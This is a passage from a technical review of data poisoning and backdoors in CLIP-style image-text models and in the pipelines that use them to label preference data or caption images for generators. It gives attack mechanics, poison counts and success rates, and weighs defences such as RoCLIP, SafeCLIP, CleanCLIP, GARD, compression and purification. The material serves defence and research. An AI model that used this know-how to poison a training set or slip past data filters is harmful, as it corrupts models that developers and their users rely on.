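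The number of poisoned pairs seems to matter much more than their share of the dataset. When Carlini and Terzis kept 300 poisoned pairs and varied the dataset from 50,000 to three million pairs, the strength of the backdoor hardly changed. With 75 poisoned pairs, its strength held steady up to about a million pairs and then fell. If this pattern continued, an attacker would need to poison a smaller fraction of the data as datasets grew. The LAION-400M attack also worked at a tiny poison rate, but it used 1,000 pairs for each target, and nobody has established the minimum number needed at that scale.

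Memorisation probably explains much of the effect. Contrastive models fit their training pairs far better than new ones, so they learn many individual pairings as well as general rules. They can therefore learn a false caption for one unusual photo, since few other pairs contradict it. The link between a backdoor patch and its target caption faces even less contradiction, because the patch appears only in poisoned training images, always with that caption.

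Larger models also learned the backdoor more reliably. In Carlini and Terzis's tests, a model with one million parameters never learned it, one with five million sometimes did, and one with 30 million did in all eight training runs. A bigger model has more room to store exceptions without getting ordinary pictures wrong. These models are all small by current standards, and the trend might not continue indefinitely.

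Poisoning can also succeed very early in training. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2024) found in *Better Safe than Sorry* that, at a poison rate of 0.01%, they could no longer tell poisoned pairs from clean ones by image-text similarity after one pass through the data. This leaves a defender little time to notice a problem during training, whereas attacks on image classifiers usually need several passes to work.

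### What limits the attack

Poisoned pairs affect a contrastive model only if someone trains the model on them. Most developers of preference pipelines do not train one from scratch. If they download a trained model and do not change its weights, false captions in their own image collection cannot alter it. However, they must trust whoever trained the model and whoever published the copy they downloaded.

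An attacker can also poison a finished model by training it further. Bansal and colleagues took OpenAI's public CLIP, trained on 400 million pairs, and fine-tuned it on another 500,000, of which 1,500 (0.3%) contained a trigger. The backdoor worked on 94.6% of test pictures, and ordinary accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 58.4%. The poison rate was much higher than in the experiments that started from scratch, but an attacker who uploads their own version of a popular model can choose any rate.

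For the targeted attack, the attacker needs a copy of the target picture before training begins. The target could be a famous photograph or a company's logo, but not a photo that hasn't been taken yet. A backdoor doesn't require a copy of the target, but the attacker must later get the trigger into the pictures or queries that the model processes. In a preference pipeline, the attacker would usually have to plant poisoned images twice, once in the contrastive model's training data and again in the images the developer uses to make pairs.

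Some triggers also need more poisoned data. In their 2024 experiments, Yang and colleagues poisoned 0.05% of the data for a visible patch, but 0.15% for three other kinds of backdoor, including faint patterns and slight distortions, because lower rates did not work. In a dataset of three million images, these rates amount to 1,500 and 4,500 poisoned images.

### RoCLIP

RoCLIP was the first defence designed to work while a contrastive model trains on possibly poisoned data. Yang and colleagues noticed that clean pairs reinforce one another. Thousands of dog photos with dog captions pull the model in roughly the same direction, while a dog photo with a truck caption pulls against them. As a result, the similarity between image and caption rises faster for clean pairs than for poisoned ones early in training.

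RoCLIP uses this head start to break up suspect pairs:

1. It keeps a pool of captions drawn at random from the dataset and continually replaces the oldest with new ones. In the main experiments the pool was 2% of the size of the dataset.
2. In every third pass through the data, it ignores each image's own caption and looks for the caption in the pool that is closest to the image. It trains on that match instead.
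3. In the other passes, it trains on the original pairs. Throughout, it crops, flips and recolours the images and makes small changes to the wording of the captions.

If photo A has the false caption "a green traffic light", the closest text in the pool might be "cars waiting at a red light", and the model then learns from a correct caption for that pass. A correctly captioned photo usually gets a caption similar to its own, so the exchange does less harm to its training signal.

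On one million pairs from Conceptual Captions, RoCLIP cut the targeted attack's success from 15 of 16 pictures to 2 of 16 and the backdoor's from 78% to zero. When RoCLIP did its matching in every second pass instead of every third, the targeted attack still succeeded on only 2 of 16 pictures at a poison rate of 1%, far higher than an attacker would normally need.

A smaller experiment, on 100,000 pairs, suggests that the changes to images and wording provide much of the protection. These changes alone reduced the success rate of backdoor attacks from 42% to 0.3% and of targeted attacks from 75% to 12.5%. Adding the pool reduced both to zero.

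Linear probes on the model's embeddings became more accurate in nearly every test, by up to 12 percentage points, but zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 9.6% to 6.6%. A pipeline relies on the model's zero-shot ability when it compares images with captions. Matching more often reduced zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10, an easier benchmark, from 34.9% to 21.3%.

A year later the same researchers repeated the comparison on all of Conceptual Captions. The model trained with RoCLIP scored 5.8% on ImageNet, compared with 19.4% for ordinary CLIP. They had trained the RoCLIP model for only half as long, because longer training made it easier to poison, so the shorter training may explain part of the gap.

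### SafeCLIP

SafeCLIP, a method from a 2024 paper, is designed to avoid this loss by keeping poisoned pairs out of the contrastive objective altogether, instead of training on them in some passes and breaking them up in others.

1. For five passes, the model learns from images and captions separately. Similar pictures move together and similar texts move together, but the model does not yet match any image with a caption, so a false pairing cannot teach it anything.
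2. It makes one pass with the ordinary contrastive loss at about a hundredth of the usual learning rate. This is enough to connect large groups, such as dog pictures and dog captions, without fixing individual pairs in place.
3. It measures the similarity of every pair and fits two overlapping bell curves to the results, one for high similarities and one for low. Pairs that belong to the high group with a probability above 0.9 go into a "safe" set and the rest into a "risky" set.
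4. It trains with the contrastive loss on the safe pairs only, and keeps learning from the risky images and captions separately. After each pass it measures all the pairs again and lets the safe set grow by 1% of the data.

In a test on one million pairs, the safe set initially held about 11% of the data, and its poison rate was below 0.0004%, compared with 0.05% in the whole dataset. The result was sensitive to the number of slow passes in the cautious second step. With one pass, 0.09% of the poisoned pairs ended up in the safe set, compared with 6.8% with two passes. With none, 12.3% ended up there, because the model had not yet learned which images and captions belonged together.

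Yang and colleagues report that, on Conceptual Captions, SafeCLIP reduced the success rate of the targeted attack from 94% to zero. It also reduced the success rates of four backdoors, which had ranged from 58% to 100%, to at most 0.3%. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 18.2%, close to the 19.4% of ordinary CLIP, and the average over ten benchmarks rose slightly. The targeted result is again based on only 16 pictures, so the standard 95% interval for the success rate extends to about 21%. The defence was somewhat weaker on a smaller dataset, Visual Genome, where one backdoor still worked on 5% of test pictures.

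SafeCLIP assumes that a poisoned image and its caption look unrelated. The SafeCLIP paper also tests patched images with correct captions, and reports that about 95% of them went into the risky set and that the backdoor failed.

### CleanCLIP

CleanCLIP repairs a model already trained on poisoned data. It needs a set of clean image-caption pairs but not the original training data, so it suits a developer who has downloaded a model they do not fully trust.

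Bansal and colleagues observe that a backdoor is a false link between a pattern in images and a word in captions. They fine-tune the model on the clean pairs with two losses. One is the usual contrastive loss. The other handles each modality separately. It pulls an image towards an altered copy of itself and away from other images, and does the same for captions. The alterations include changes of colour and shape for images, and synonyms and deleted words for captions. The image half of the model must use the whole picture to do well on this second loss, so a patch that overrides everything else hurts its performance.

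Neither loss is sufficient alone. The test used a model trained on Conceptual Captions with 1,500 patched pictures, and 100,000 clean pairs to repair it.

| Fine-tuning | Backdoor success | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 19.1% |
| Contrastive loss only | 99.8% | 18.5% |
| Separate losses only | 0.9% | 13.1% |
| Both (CleanCLIP) | 10.5% | 18.1% |

Further ordinary training on clean data barely weakened the backdoor, presumably because the clean pictures never contain the patch, so nothing in the training pushes the model to unlearn it. The separate losses alone removed the backdoor but damaged the connection between images and text. Combining them with ordinary training kept most of the accuracy and removed most of the backdoor. On the public CLIP model that the researchers had poisoned through fine-tuning, CleanCLIP lowered the backdoor's success rate from 94.6% to 17%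 and accuracy from 58.4% to 57%.

Clean data is essential, since the patch still worked on 91% of test pictures when Bansal and colleagues used the same two losses to train a model from scratch on poisoned data. They also found that ordinary supervised training on 50,000 labelled images brought backdoor success to nearly zero. This is a simpler solution for anyone who only needs a classifier, but it is not an option for a pipeline that compares images with free text.

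### Later tests of the defences

Yao and colleagues tested ToxicTextCLIP against all three defences, and none of them stopped it. The table gives their results on Conceptual Captions. For the targeted attack, it shows how many of the pictures received the wrong label. For the text triggers, it shows how often a query containing the trigger returned a boat picture first.

| Defence | Targeted attack | Trigger sentence | Trigger word |
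|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 99% | 93% |
| RoCLIP | 71% | 91% | 48% |
| SafeCLIP | 64% | 61% | 30% |
| CleanCLIP | 75% | 87% | 91% |

SafeCLIP did best in every column but still failed more than half the time against two of the three attacks. Better captions only partly explain this. The older mmPoison attack also succeeded on 25% of pictures under SafeCLIP and 33% under RoCLIP, though the designers of both methods had reported at most 12.5% in similar tests.

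The experiments differ in ways that could matter. Yao and colleagues trained with RoCLIP and SafeCLIP for only ten passes, whereas their designers used 24 and 48, and SafeCLIP admits data gradually over many passes. CleanCLIP's designers had tested it only on backdoors in images. But a developer who adopts one of these defences will not reproduce its designers' settings exactly either, so the weaker results are probably a better guide to what to expect.

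Newer image triggers are also a problem for RoCLIP and CleanCLIP. In *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both defences against nine backdoors at a poison rate of 0.5%. Without a defence, the backdoors worked on 80% of test pictures on average. CleanCLIP lowered this to 20% and RoCLIP to 7%. Both did much worse against BadCLIP, which tunes its trigger to CLIP's own embeddings and still succeeded 90% of the time after CleanCLIP and 47% after RoCLIP. ImageNet accuracy fell from 59% to 54% with CleanCLIP and to 45% with RoCLIP, so RoCLIP again reduced accuracy more. Training on Conceptual Captions alone gives an accuracy far below 59%, so these models had presumably started from a pretrained CLIP, a situation for which RoCLIP was not designed.

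Chen and colleagues tested SafeCLIP only for detecting poisoned pairs. To catch every one, it would have had to flag 62% of the clean pairs as well. These false positives do less harm than they would if SafeCLIP discarded the pairs it flags, and it can tolerate a few mistakes.

*CleanCLIP* has had the most outside testing. According to *Perturb and Recover* (2024), it works well when the trigger resembles one of the alterations it applies to images during the repair, such as random noise, and poorly otherwise. Adding a matching alteration let CleanCLIP remove one of the resistant triggers but not another. Defenders usually do not know what the trigger looks like, and they cannot add an alteration for every possibility.

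The choice of clean data matters at least as much. In *GARD* (November 2026), Wang, Cai and colleagues poisoned a widely used version of CLIP with six backdoors, then tried to repair it. When they used CleanCLIP with 500,000 clean pairs from Conceptual Captions, two of the backdoors worked less than 1% of the time, but the others still worked between 8% and 77% of the time. With 20,000 ImageNet pictures instead, four of the six still worked more than 80% of the time. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of clean data, but they also changed its source.

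Wang and colleagues' own method, GARD, searches for the changes to a clean picture that move its embedding furthest, instead of using a fixed list of alterations. It looks for changes across the whole picture and within a small square, then trains the model to ignore them. With the same 20,000 pictures, it cut the success rate of all six backdoors to below 1%, while ordinary accuracy fell by less than three percentage points. It also withstood attacks that Wang and colleagues designed to defeat it, though no outside group has yet tried. GARD needs a fair amount of clean data. With only 1,000 pictures, one backdoor still worked 88% of the time.

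## A contrastive model as the judge of captions

A developer can also use a contrastive image-text model as the labeller. The model scores how well each caption fits an image, and the caption with the higher score becomes the chosen output. Poisoning the model by one of the methods in the previous section could then corrupt the preference pairs.

*CLIP-DPO* (Ouali, Bulat and colleagues, 2024), from Samsung's AI centre in Cambridge, is the best-documented pipeline of this kind. It is now mainly of historical interest, but each of its steps is public, so it is possible to work out where a poisoned judge would do harm and where it would fail.

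### The CLIP-DPO pipeline

Ouali and colleagues wanted to reduce hallucinations without paying for GPT-4V to grade answers. They reused 2.9 million images from the training data of MobileVLM-v2, a family of small VLMs. About two million came from three collections of web images. One is SBU, a set of captioned Flickr photographs. The other two are the pretraining sets of LLaVA, an open VLM, whose developers took the images from web lists that include CC3M and LAION. Most of the rest came from research datasets such as COCO.

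The pipeline then made pairs as follows:

1. Each MobileVLM-v2 model that took part wrote five captions per image, one for each of five differently worded prompts.
2. A large CLIP model computed the similarity between each caption and its image and sorted the captions by score.
3. The pipeline dropped captions that scored below a threshold, for which the paper gives 28.0 as an example. (The scores appear to be cosine similarities multiplied by 100.) It also dropped long captions, because CLIP learned mostly from short ones.
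4. Among the remaining captions for an image, it looked for two of similar length whose scores differed by more than about 2.0. It kept the two with the largest difference and marked the higher-scoring one as chosen.
5. The VLM trained on the pairs with DPO, in a single pass.

A smaller part of the data consisted of questions. A language model wrote two questions per image from the captions and marked one answer to each as right and one as wrong. CLIP then only filtered out vague questions, such as "What is the central focus of the image?", and questions whose right answer fitted the image poorly.

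The final set had 750,000 pairs, of which 50,000 were questions. CLIP decided the preference label for the other 700,000, about 93% of the set, and nobody checked its decisions one by one.

### How well CLIP judged

Before building the dataset, Ouali and colleagues tested whether CLIP could recognise a false caption. They took 1,000 good captions and had GPT-4 write three false versions of each. One version added an object, one changed an attribute such as a colour, and one changed a relation, for example by turning a standing dog into a sitting one. They kept only the false captions that LLaVA-1.5, the VLM they hoped to improve, rated as more likely than the true one, which left 256 hard cases.

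CLIP ranked the true caption first in 59% to 83% of the hard pairs, depending on the type of error, and did best on added objects. Guessing would give 50%, and each type had only 61 to 119 pairs, so the lowest figure is barely distinguishable from chance. Even without an attacker, a judge like this would prefer the false caption in many hard pairs.

Training on its choices still helped. The table shows results on AMBER, a hallucination benchmark whose main score combines how accurately a model describes images with how well it answers yes-or-no questions about them.

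| Model | AMBER score before | After | Descriptions with a hallucination before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 83.5 | 89.6 | 36.4% | 16.6% |
| MobileVLM-v2 1.7B | 81.4 | 85.3 | 8.9% | 10.8% |
| MobileVLM-v2 3B | 86.0 | 87.8 | 11.1% | 13.1% |
| MobileVLM-v2 7B | 84.9 | 88.3 | 10.4% | 10.1% |

LLaVA-1.5 improved on both measures. The two smallest models improved almost entirely at answering questions, and their descriptions contained hallucinations slightly more often than before. Averages on six general benchmarks changed by less than one point.

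Ouali and colleagues repeated the work on the smallest model with different judges. With three of the four judges, the trained VLM scored between 84.3 and 85.3 on AMBER. With the fourth, a smaller CLIP model from OpenAI, it scored 79.8, below the 81.4 it had scored before any preference training. Some of the gap could come from the filters, since a score of 28.0 need not mean the same thing in two CLIP models. But the result shows that replacing the judge can turn an improvement into a loss, even when the new judge has not been poisoned.

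### CLIP in later pipelines

Recent pipelines do not seem to rely on CLIP alone to choose between two captions. One reason is that CLIP reads at most 77 tokens, and current VLMs write much longer descriptions. Another is that its scores often disagree with human judgments. *CapArena* (2025) compared automatic scores with people's verdicts on pairs of detailed captions, with ties allowed. CLIPScore, the standard way of grading captions by CLIP similarity, agreed with people on only about a third of the pairs. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) trained models to fill in missing parts of images and found that preference labels from CLIPScore gave nearly the same results as random labels.

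Stronger models have replaced contrastive models as judges of captions. In *Structured Stateful Relational Scripts with a High-Quality Dataset* (2026), a captioning model writes 20 captions for each video clip, and Gemini 3.1 Pro forms preference pairs by comparing them with a caption that experts constructed. Other pipelines avoid ranking by inserting an error into a trusted caption.

CLIP is still used for secondary tasks. *AdaViP* (2025) removes objects from a photograph to make several edited copies, then uses CLIP to select the copy that fits the chosen answer worst as the rejected image. *DAMA* (2025) uses CLIP to estimate how hard a pair is to tell apart, after something else has labelled the pair.

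*DA-DPO* (Qiu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) does the same but combines CLIP's estimate with a VLM's, because CLIP was better at sorting caption pairs and the VLM at sorting question pairs. The combined estimate multiplies the DPO constant β by a number between 1 and 2. A poisoned CLIP here could cause a pair to get too much or too little weight in training, but it could not swap the chosen and rejected answers.

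Developers also still use CLIP as a reward, so its scores again influence which text a model learns to write. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) rewards a model when its description of a video has a high CLIP similarity to the frames, and *Re³Cap* (2026) lists CLIP scores among several rewards that developers use for captioning.

### What a poisoned judge would do

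In an invented example, a VLM has written two captions for a photograph of a junction with a red traffic light. An attacker has poisoned the CLIP model so that the photograph's embedding lies closer to the embedding of "a green traffic light".

| Caption | Score from a clean CLIP | Score from the poisoned CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| "A red traffic light above an empty road" | 31.2 | 28.4 |
| "A green traffic light above an empty road" | 28.6 | 31.5 |

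The clean model scores "red" 2.6 points higher than "green", making it the chosen caption, while the poisoned model scores "green" 3.1 points higher. Both captions score above 28.0 with either model, their lengths match, and the difference exceeds 2.0, so the pair passes every filter even when its labels are swapped. The filters cannot detect the swap because they rely on the same scores as the ranking. DPO then raises the probability of "green" relative to "red" for this photograph.

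Several things have to go right for the attacker before this happens.

CLIP can only choose among the captions it receives, so in this example an unpoisoned VLM has to call a red light green on its own. The MobileVLM-v2 models hallucinate in roughly one in ten descriptions on AMBER, but any particular hallucination is much rarer. A poisoned judge would therefore be best at reinforcing mistakes that the VLM already makes. An attacker could get around this limit by altering an image so that the captioner writes the wrong text, but that is a separate attack. The question part of the data always includes a false answer, because the language model writes one on purpose, but CLIP does not decide which answer is right there.

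An attacker who poisoned CLIP against one photograph also needs that photograph to be in the image pool, where it will produce at most one caption pair. A backdoor can affect many pairs, but only if many images in the pool carry the trigger. Suppose the attacker controlled 200, or 0.01%, of the two million web images. About a quarter of all images in the pool ended up in a caption pair, so the attacker could expect to corrupt only about 50 of the 750,000 pairs, even if CLIP swapped the labels in every pair made from those 200 images.

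Finally, the swapped pair has to pass the filters. If the poisoning had lowered the "red" caption's score to 26, the pipeline would have discarded that caption. The two captions must also have the largest score difference of any suitable pair for that image. This is plausible when there are few captions, because a poisoned model would probably raise the score of every caption that mentions green and lower the score of every caption that mentions red.

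CLIP-DPO's success with a fallible judge offers only limited reassurance about poisoning. An unpoisoned CLIP model's errors go in many directions and may partly cancel out over 700,000 pairs, whereas a backdoor's errors all go in the same direction, and ordinary tests would hardly detect them.

General benchmarks can miss differences in how well reward models judge hallucinations. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* divided its altered captions by whether CLIP could detect their errors and trained a reward model on each group. The two models scored about the same on a general benchmark but differed by 6.4 points in judging hallucinations.

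The attacker is probably better off when CLIP supplies a reward than when it ranks a fixed set of captions. The VLM writes new text throughout training, and each rewarded step makes similar text more likely. A false caption that was rare at the start could become common if the VLM produces it at least sometimes.

### Tests of backdoored CLIP models

No published experiment appears to have used a poisoned CLIP model to rank captions and then trained a VLM on the result. The closest is *Beyond Native Success* (Xiang, Yang and Jiang, 2026), which reproduced five known attacks on CLIP, froze the poisoned models, and measured the effects of using them for different tasks.

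The attacks' effect depended heavily on the task. When the model had to choose among ten short labels, three of the attacks made it give the attacker's label to more than 99.9% of images with the trigger. This fell to about 10%, the rate expected by chance, when the researchers replaced the poisoned image encoder with a clean one. In a search task matching images with text, the same three poisoned models showed almost no effect, at 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1. ToxicTextCLIP, the caption-based attack from the previous section, had little effect in either test.

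Ranking captions resembles both jobs. CLIP compares one image with a few texts, as in the labelling test, but the texts are full sentences, often similar to one another, and perhaps none names the attacker's target. The near-perfect success rate with ten labels is therefore an upper limit on the attack's success rate in caption ranking.

Xiang and colleagues also built a backdoor into CLIP's text encoder, so that the model treated a query containing a trigger as a query for something else. This attacker alters the model directly and then distributes it. In one test, an unpoisoned image generator produced several candidate pictures and the poisoned CLIP model chose among them. With the trigger in the query, the model chose the attacker's target 75 percentage points more often. The five older attacks did not help the attacker in this test.

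This is good evidence that a poisoned CLIP model can corrupt the choices of an otherwise clean pipeline. But it concerns choosing an image for a text, so it applies more directly to preference pairs for image generators than to captions. To use the same backdoor against a caption ranker, the attacker would need the VLM to write a caption containing the trigger. Xiang and colleagues also note that the poisoned model can promote only targets that are already among the candidates.

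There is also no evidence that the swapped labels would change a model trained on them. A text-only experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) suggests that the effect would be imperfect. After DPO on data with 10% of the preference pairs poisoned, the models ranked the attacker's response higher on nearly all of the poisoned pairs, but they wrote such responses to new prompts much less reliably.

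### Other labellers

A large VLM is a more accurate judge than CLIP, but still not a dependable one. Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, tested unpoisoned judges on pairs of images in which the correct one showed something unusual and the wrong one something familiar. For example, a prompt might ask for a bird behind a tree stump. The correct image shows a penguin behind the stump, and the wrong one shows a robin in front of it. Depending on the subject, people chose correctly in 82% to 91% of cases, GPT-5 in 51% to 56%, and CLIPScore in 25% to 32%. The pairs were deliberately misleading, so these figures are weak evidence of how judges perform on ordinary data, but they show that a judge can be wrong in a consistent direction without any poisoning.

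Language models that act as judges can also have backdoors. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BadJudge*, poisoned 1% of the training data of a text-only judge and tripled the score it gave the attacker's model. With 10% of the data poisoned, a judge that ranked documents put the poisoned document first 97% of the time. In the scoring experiments, the attacker had also trained the model under evaluation to include the trigger in every answer, which an attacker on a caption pipeline could not normally do. Averaging the weights of separately trained judges reduced the attack's success to nearly zero.

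An attacker may not need to poison a multimodal judge. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* that small changes to an image can inflate the score an unmodified judge gives it.

The video pipeline with the expert captions avoids this weakness because Gemini receives only text, so a visual trigger in the clip cannot reach it. However, experts must produce a trusted caption for every clip. Where that is too much work, a second judge from an unrelated source is an easier precaution. In the invented example, a clean second judge would have ranked the red caption first, and the disagreement would have given the developer a reason to discard the pair or have a person look at the photograph.

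## Images that make an automatic captioner write the wrong text

A poisoned judge can only choose among the captions it receives, so an attacker benefits if one of them is false. One way to produce a false caption is to alter a picture so that the captioning model misidentifies it. In 2025 a research team followed such pictures from the captioner into the training of image generators, and named the attack adversarial mislabelling.

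### Who writes the captions

The team first surveyed 13 image generators released between October 2022 and October 2024. The developers of three (SDXL, Lumina-T2X and FLUX) had published nothing concrete about the training images or captions. Of the other ten, nine were trained at least partly on web images, and eight were trained on captions written by a VLM. The two trained without VLM captions, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, were also the oldest. OpenAI and Google wrote captions with their own private models, while the developers of the other six generators used public ones, which an attacker can download and study.

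The practice has since become standard, according to the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026). For example, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) used one public model, Qwen3-VL, to caption the 168 million images in the main experiments of *i1*. They also note that many leading developers release a model's weights but not its training data, so outsiders often cannot tell which captioner a developer used.

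Recaptioned datasets contain too many captions for people to read, and developers differ in what they check automatically. For MONET, Aubin and colleagues used about 79% of their 175,000 GPU-hours to recaption images with four models. Their filters removed images for poor quality, unsafe content, duplication, watermarks or an unwanted source, but not for inaccurate new captions. The developers of Ovis-Image do discard severely mismatched captions, according to the *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025). But *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) finds that releases of recaptioned data rarely include an audit of the captions against the images.

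### A statue captioned as a cat

Recaptioning defeats the simplest kind of dirty-label poison. If an attacker posts a photograph of a statue with the caption "a cat", a VLM replaces the caption with something like "a stone statue in a park".

Some pipelines give the captioner an image's original web caption along with the image, so a false caption could influence the new one. *From Pixels to Prose* (Singla, Yue and colleagues, 2024) describes PixelProse, a set of 16 million recaptioned web images. The researchers sometimes included the original caption in the captioner's input because it can supply a name such as "Taj Mahal".

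In adversarial mislabelling, the attacker makes changes to a photograph of a statue that are too small for a person to notice. The attacker chooses these changes so that the captioner's image encoder represents the photograph almost as it would represent a real picture of a cat. The captioner's language model works from that representation, so it writes a fluent description of a cat regardless of the photograph's web caption. The pipeline then stores the description with the statue photograph, and a generator that trains on enough of these pairs draws statues when a user asks for a cat.

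An attacker can get the effect of a false caption without writing any text by using an image that makes the captioner write the wrong one. Nightshade images also survive recaptioning, but the attacker must tailor them to the generator that will train on them. An image that targets the captioner only has to mislead that captioner, which several generators may share.

### Results on captioners

The team tested three public captioners, LLaVA, xGen-MM (also called BLIP-3) and CogVLM, on two large image collections. For each collection, they picked 25 random pairs of common subjects, like the cat and the statue. They counted an attack as successful only if the caption named the false subject, did not name the true one, and matched a real picture of the false subject better than the original photograph.

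By this fairly strict measure, the attack succeeded on 72% of images from LAION-Aesthetics and 91% of images from Photo-Concept-Bucket, averaged over the three captioners. Photo-Concept-Bucket has more detailed photographs, which probably make the changes easier to hide than a single object on a white background does. Rewording the instruction to the captioner, or asking for more or less detail, made little difference. The false captions were about as long as accurate ones.

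These figures apply when the attacker has a copy of the captioner. Images prepared for one captioner fooled another less than 1% of the time. The team then built a stronger version of the attack for captioners the attacker cannot inspect. It succeeded on 73% of images with LLaVA, 81% with xGen-MM and 19% with CogVLM. It also succeeded on 42% of images with Microsoft's commercial captioning service and 45% with Google's. The team reported the weakness to both companies, and Microsoft replied that it did not consider the weakness a security problem.

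Newer models are no safer. Jia, Qin and colleagues tested an attack of the same general kind on five commercial VLMs, with 1,000 altered images each (*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, August 2026). GPT-5.6 Luna described the attacker's subject in 56% of cases, Claude Opus 5 in 76% and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 81%. Two other GPT-5.6 models did so in about 60%.

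Jia and colleagues counted a description as a success if a judging model gave it a similarity of at least 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a description of the attacker's picture. Success is much rarer under a stricter standard. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested a different attack on slightly older commercial models, and only 3% to 15% of descriptions reached a similarity of 0.9. An attacker can often get the word "cat" into a caption but can seldom control the rest, though that word alone may be enough to poison what a generator learns about cats.

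### Results on image generators

To test the second half of the attack, the team fine-tuned three generators on 12,500 captioned images each. They attacked 25 subjects at once, with 125 mislabelled images per subject. Each subject's mislabelled images made up 1% of the training set, and all 3,125 together made up 25%, a far higher share than in the attacks on contrastive models.

The researchers then used each generator to produce ten pictures of each of the 25 subjects, and used a CLIP model to sort the pictures into 100 categories. The attack success rate is the share of pictures that CLIP did not classify as the requested subject. Stable Diffusion 2.1 had a rate of 9% even without poisoning.

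| Generator | Mislabelled images | Ordinary images with false captions |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 95% | 85% |
| SDXL | 94% | 93% |
| FLUX | 99% | 100% |

On the smallest generator, the altered images did at least as much damage as plain dirty-label poison. The team suspects that the hidden changes forced larger updates during training. The advantage disappeared on the two larger generators. The team counted any picture that failed to show a cat as a success, including pictures that were merely bad, but reports that the pictures often matched the attacker's intended substitute.

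The attack also worked with fewer images. Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed on 58% of requests with 25 mislabelled images per subject, and on 82% with 50. The team also trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 from scratch on about 500,000 images, of which 500 per subject were mislabelled (0.1% of the set for each subject, 2.5% overall), and it failed 97% of the time. That result comes from a single training run, and nobody has shown how many images the attack would need in a collection the size of MONET.

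All the poisoned images in these experiments had already fooled the captioner. A real attacker would need to plant more, since some would fail. Getting 125 false captions takes about 137 images at a mislabelling rate of 91%, and about 300 at the 42% rate for Microsoft. Both numbers are still small for an attacker who can buy expired domains.

The team repeated the training with images that had fooled the commercial services, using only four pairs of subjects. Stable Diffusion 2.1 then failed on 82% of requests when trained on Microsoft's captions and 73% when trained on Google's, although the captioners themselves made the intended mistake less than half the time.

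### Compressing images and checking captions

A developer can treat each image before captioning it, then pair the caption with the original image. The treatment only has to disturb the hidden changes, so it can require little compute. The team tested three treatments on CogVLM, using the four pairs of subjects that were easiest to attack.

| Treatment before captioning | False captions | Failures by the trained generator |
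|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0% | 4% |
| Blur | 11% | 9% |
| Random noise | 26% | 58% |

The last row shows how a partial defence can leave enough false captions to cause failures. If 26% of 125 images keep their false captions, about 32 remain, and in the earlier test, 25 were enough to make the generator fail on 58% of requests.

Developers can also filter the finished pairs. When each filter was set to discard 5% of clean pairs, filtering by image quality caught 6% of the poisoned pairs and filtering by caption quality caught 1%, because the images looked good and the captions read well. Removing the pairs that were hardest for a generator to learn caught 45%, and using CLIP to compare each image with its caption caught 100%.

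Attackers who know which checks a developer uses can prepare images that survive them, and in the team's tests this removed most of the protection from both JPEG compression and the CLIP filter. Even without this preparation, 70% to 83% of the images made for unfamiliar captioners still led to false captions after the three treatments, and the CLIP filter caught only 13%.

Jia and colleagues found similar results. On 100 images for each of six commercial models, their attack succeeded 86% of the time with no defence and 80% after JPEG compression. The best of the six treatments they tried, a trained purifier called DISCO, reduced the success rate to 59%. Compression is still worth using because it takes very little computation, but a developer should not rely on it.

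### Purifying images before captioning

Purification is a stronger defence. DiffPure adds enough random noise to an image to mask the hidden changes, then restores a clean image by removing the noise with a diffusion model, the kind of model behind most image generators. When the mislabelling team applied it to the images they had adapted to survive other defences, only 1.7% still received false captions.

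However, the restored images lose detail, which makes their captions less accurate. The average CLIP similarity between captions and original images fell from 0.31 to 0.24. Developers commonly discard pairs below 0.2, which would remove more than a quarter of the dataset. A generator trained on purified images and their captions did poorly, and when asked for two small birds on rocks by the sea, it drew no birds. Purifying 50,000 images also took more than 26 days on one older GPU, or about 45 seconds per image.

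Later work has reduced these drawbacks. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced DiffCAP, which adds noise a little at a time and stops once the image's embedding has settled. Most images then need less noise than DiffPure gives them, and lose less detail. The table shows how LLaVA performed on 500 unaltered images from each dataset. Higher caption scores mean closer agreement with human captions.

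| Test on clean images | No purification | DiffPure | DiffCAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, COCO | 115.5 | 106.5 | 120.4 |
| Captions, Flickr30k | 77.5 | 65.5 | 75.0 |
| Questions about text in images | 37.1% | 20.9% | 28.3% |

DiffCAP removes most of the penalty for captions, but it still does real harm to answers that depend on small print. It would therefore harm a pipeline that asks questions about signs or documents more than one that only describes scenes.

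Fu and colleagues also tested DiffCAP against the family of attacks that adversarial mislabelling builds on. They used CLIP to score how closely a VLM's answers matched the attacker's text. Unaltered images scored 0.42, while altered images scored 0.73 without a defence and 0.47 with DiffCAP. The researchers did not train a generator on the captions.

DiffCAP took about 1.1 seconds per image on an A100 GPU, compared with 2.3 for DiffPure. At that speed, purifying all 103.8 million images in MONET would take about 32,000 GPU-hours, a little under a fifth of the GPU-hours used to build the whole dataset. The estimate is rough because the GPUs and image sizes differ, but it suggests that purification is now practical for a large developer.

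Another option is to make the captioner harder to fool. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), attacks designed to produce a specific false caption worked almost every time on ordinary LLaVA. Versions with a more robust image encoder largely resisted them and still wrote good captions. A developer using such a captioner would not have to purify each image.

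### When a false caption becomes the chosen answer

In the mislabelling experiments, the team trained only on single captions. They built no preference pairs and did not use DPO, so the risk to preference data is an inference from how the pipelines work.

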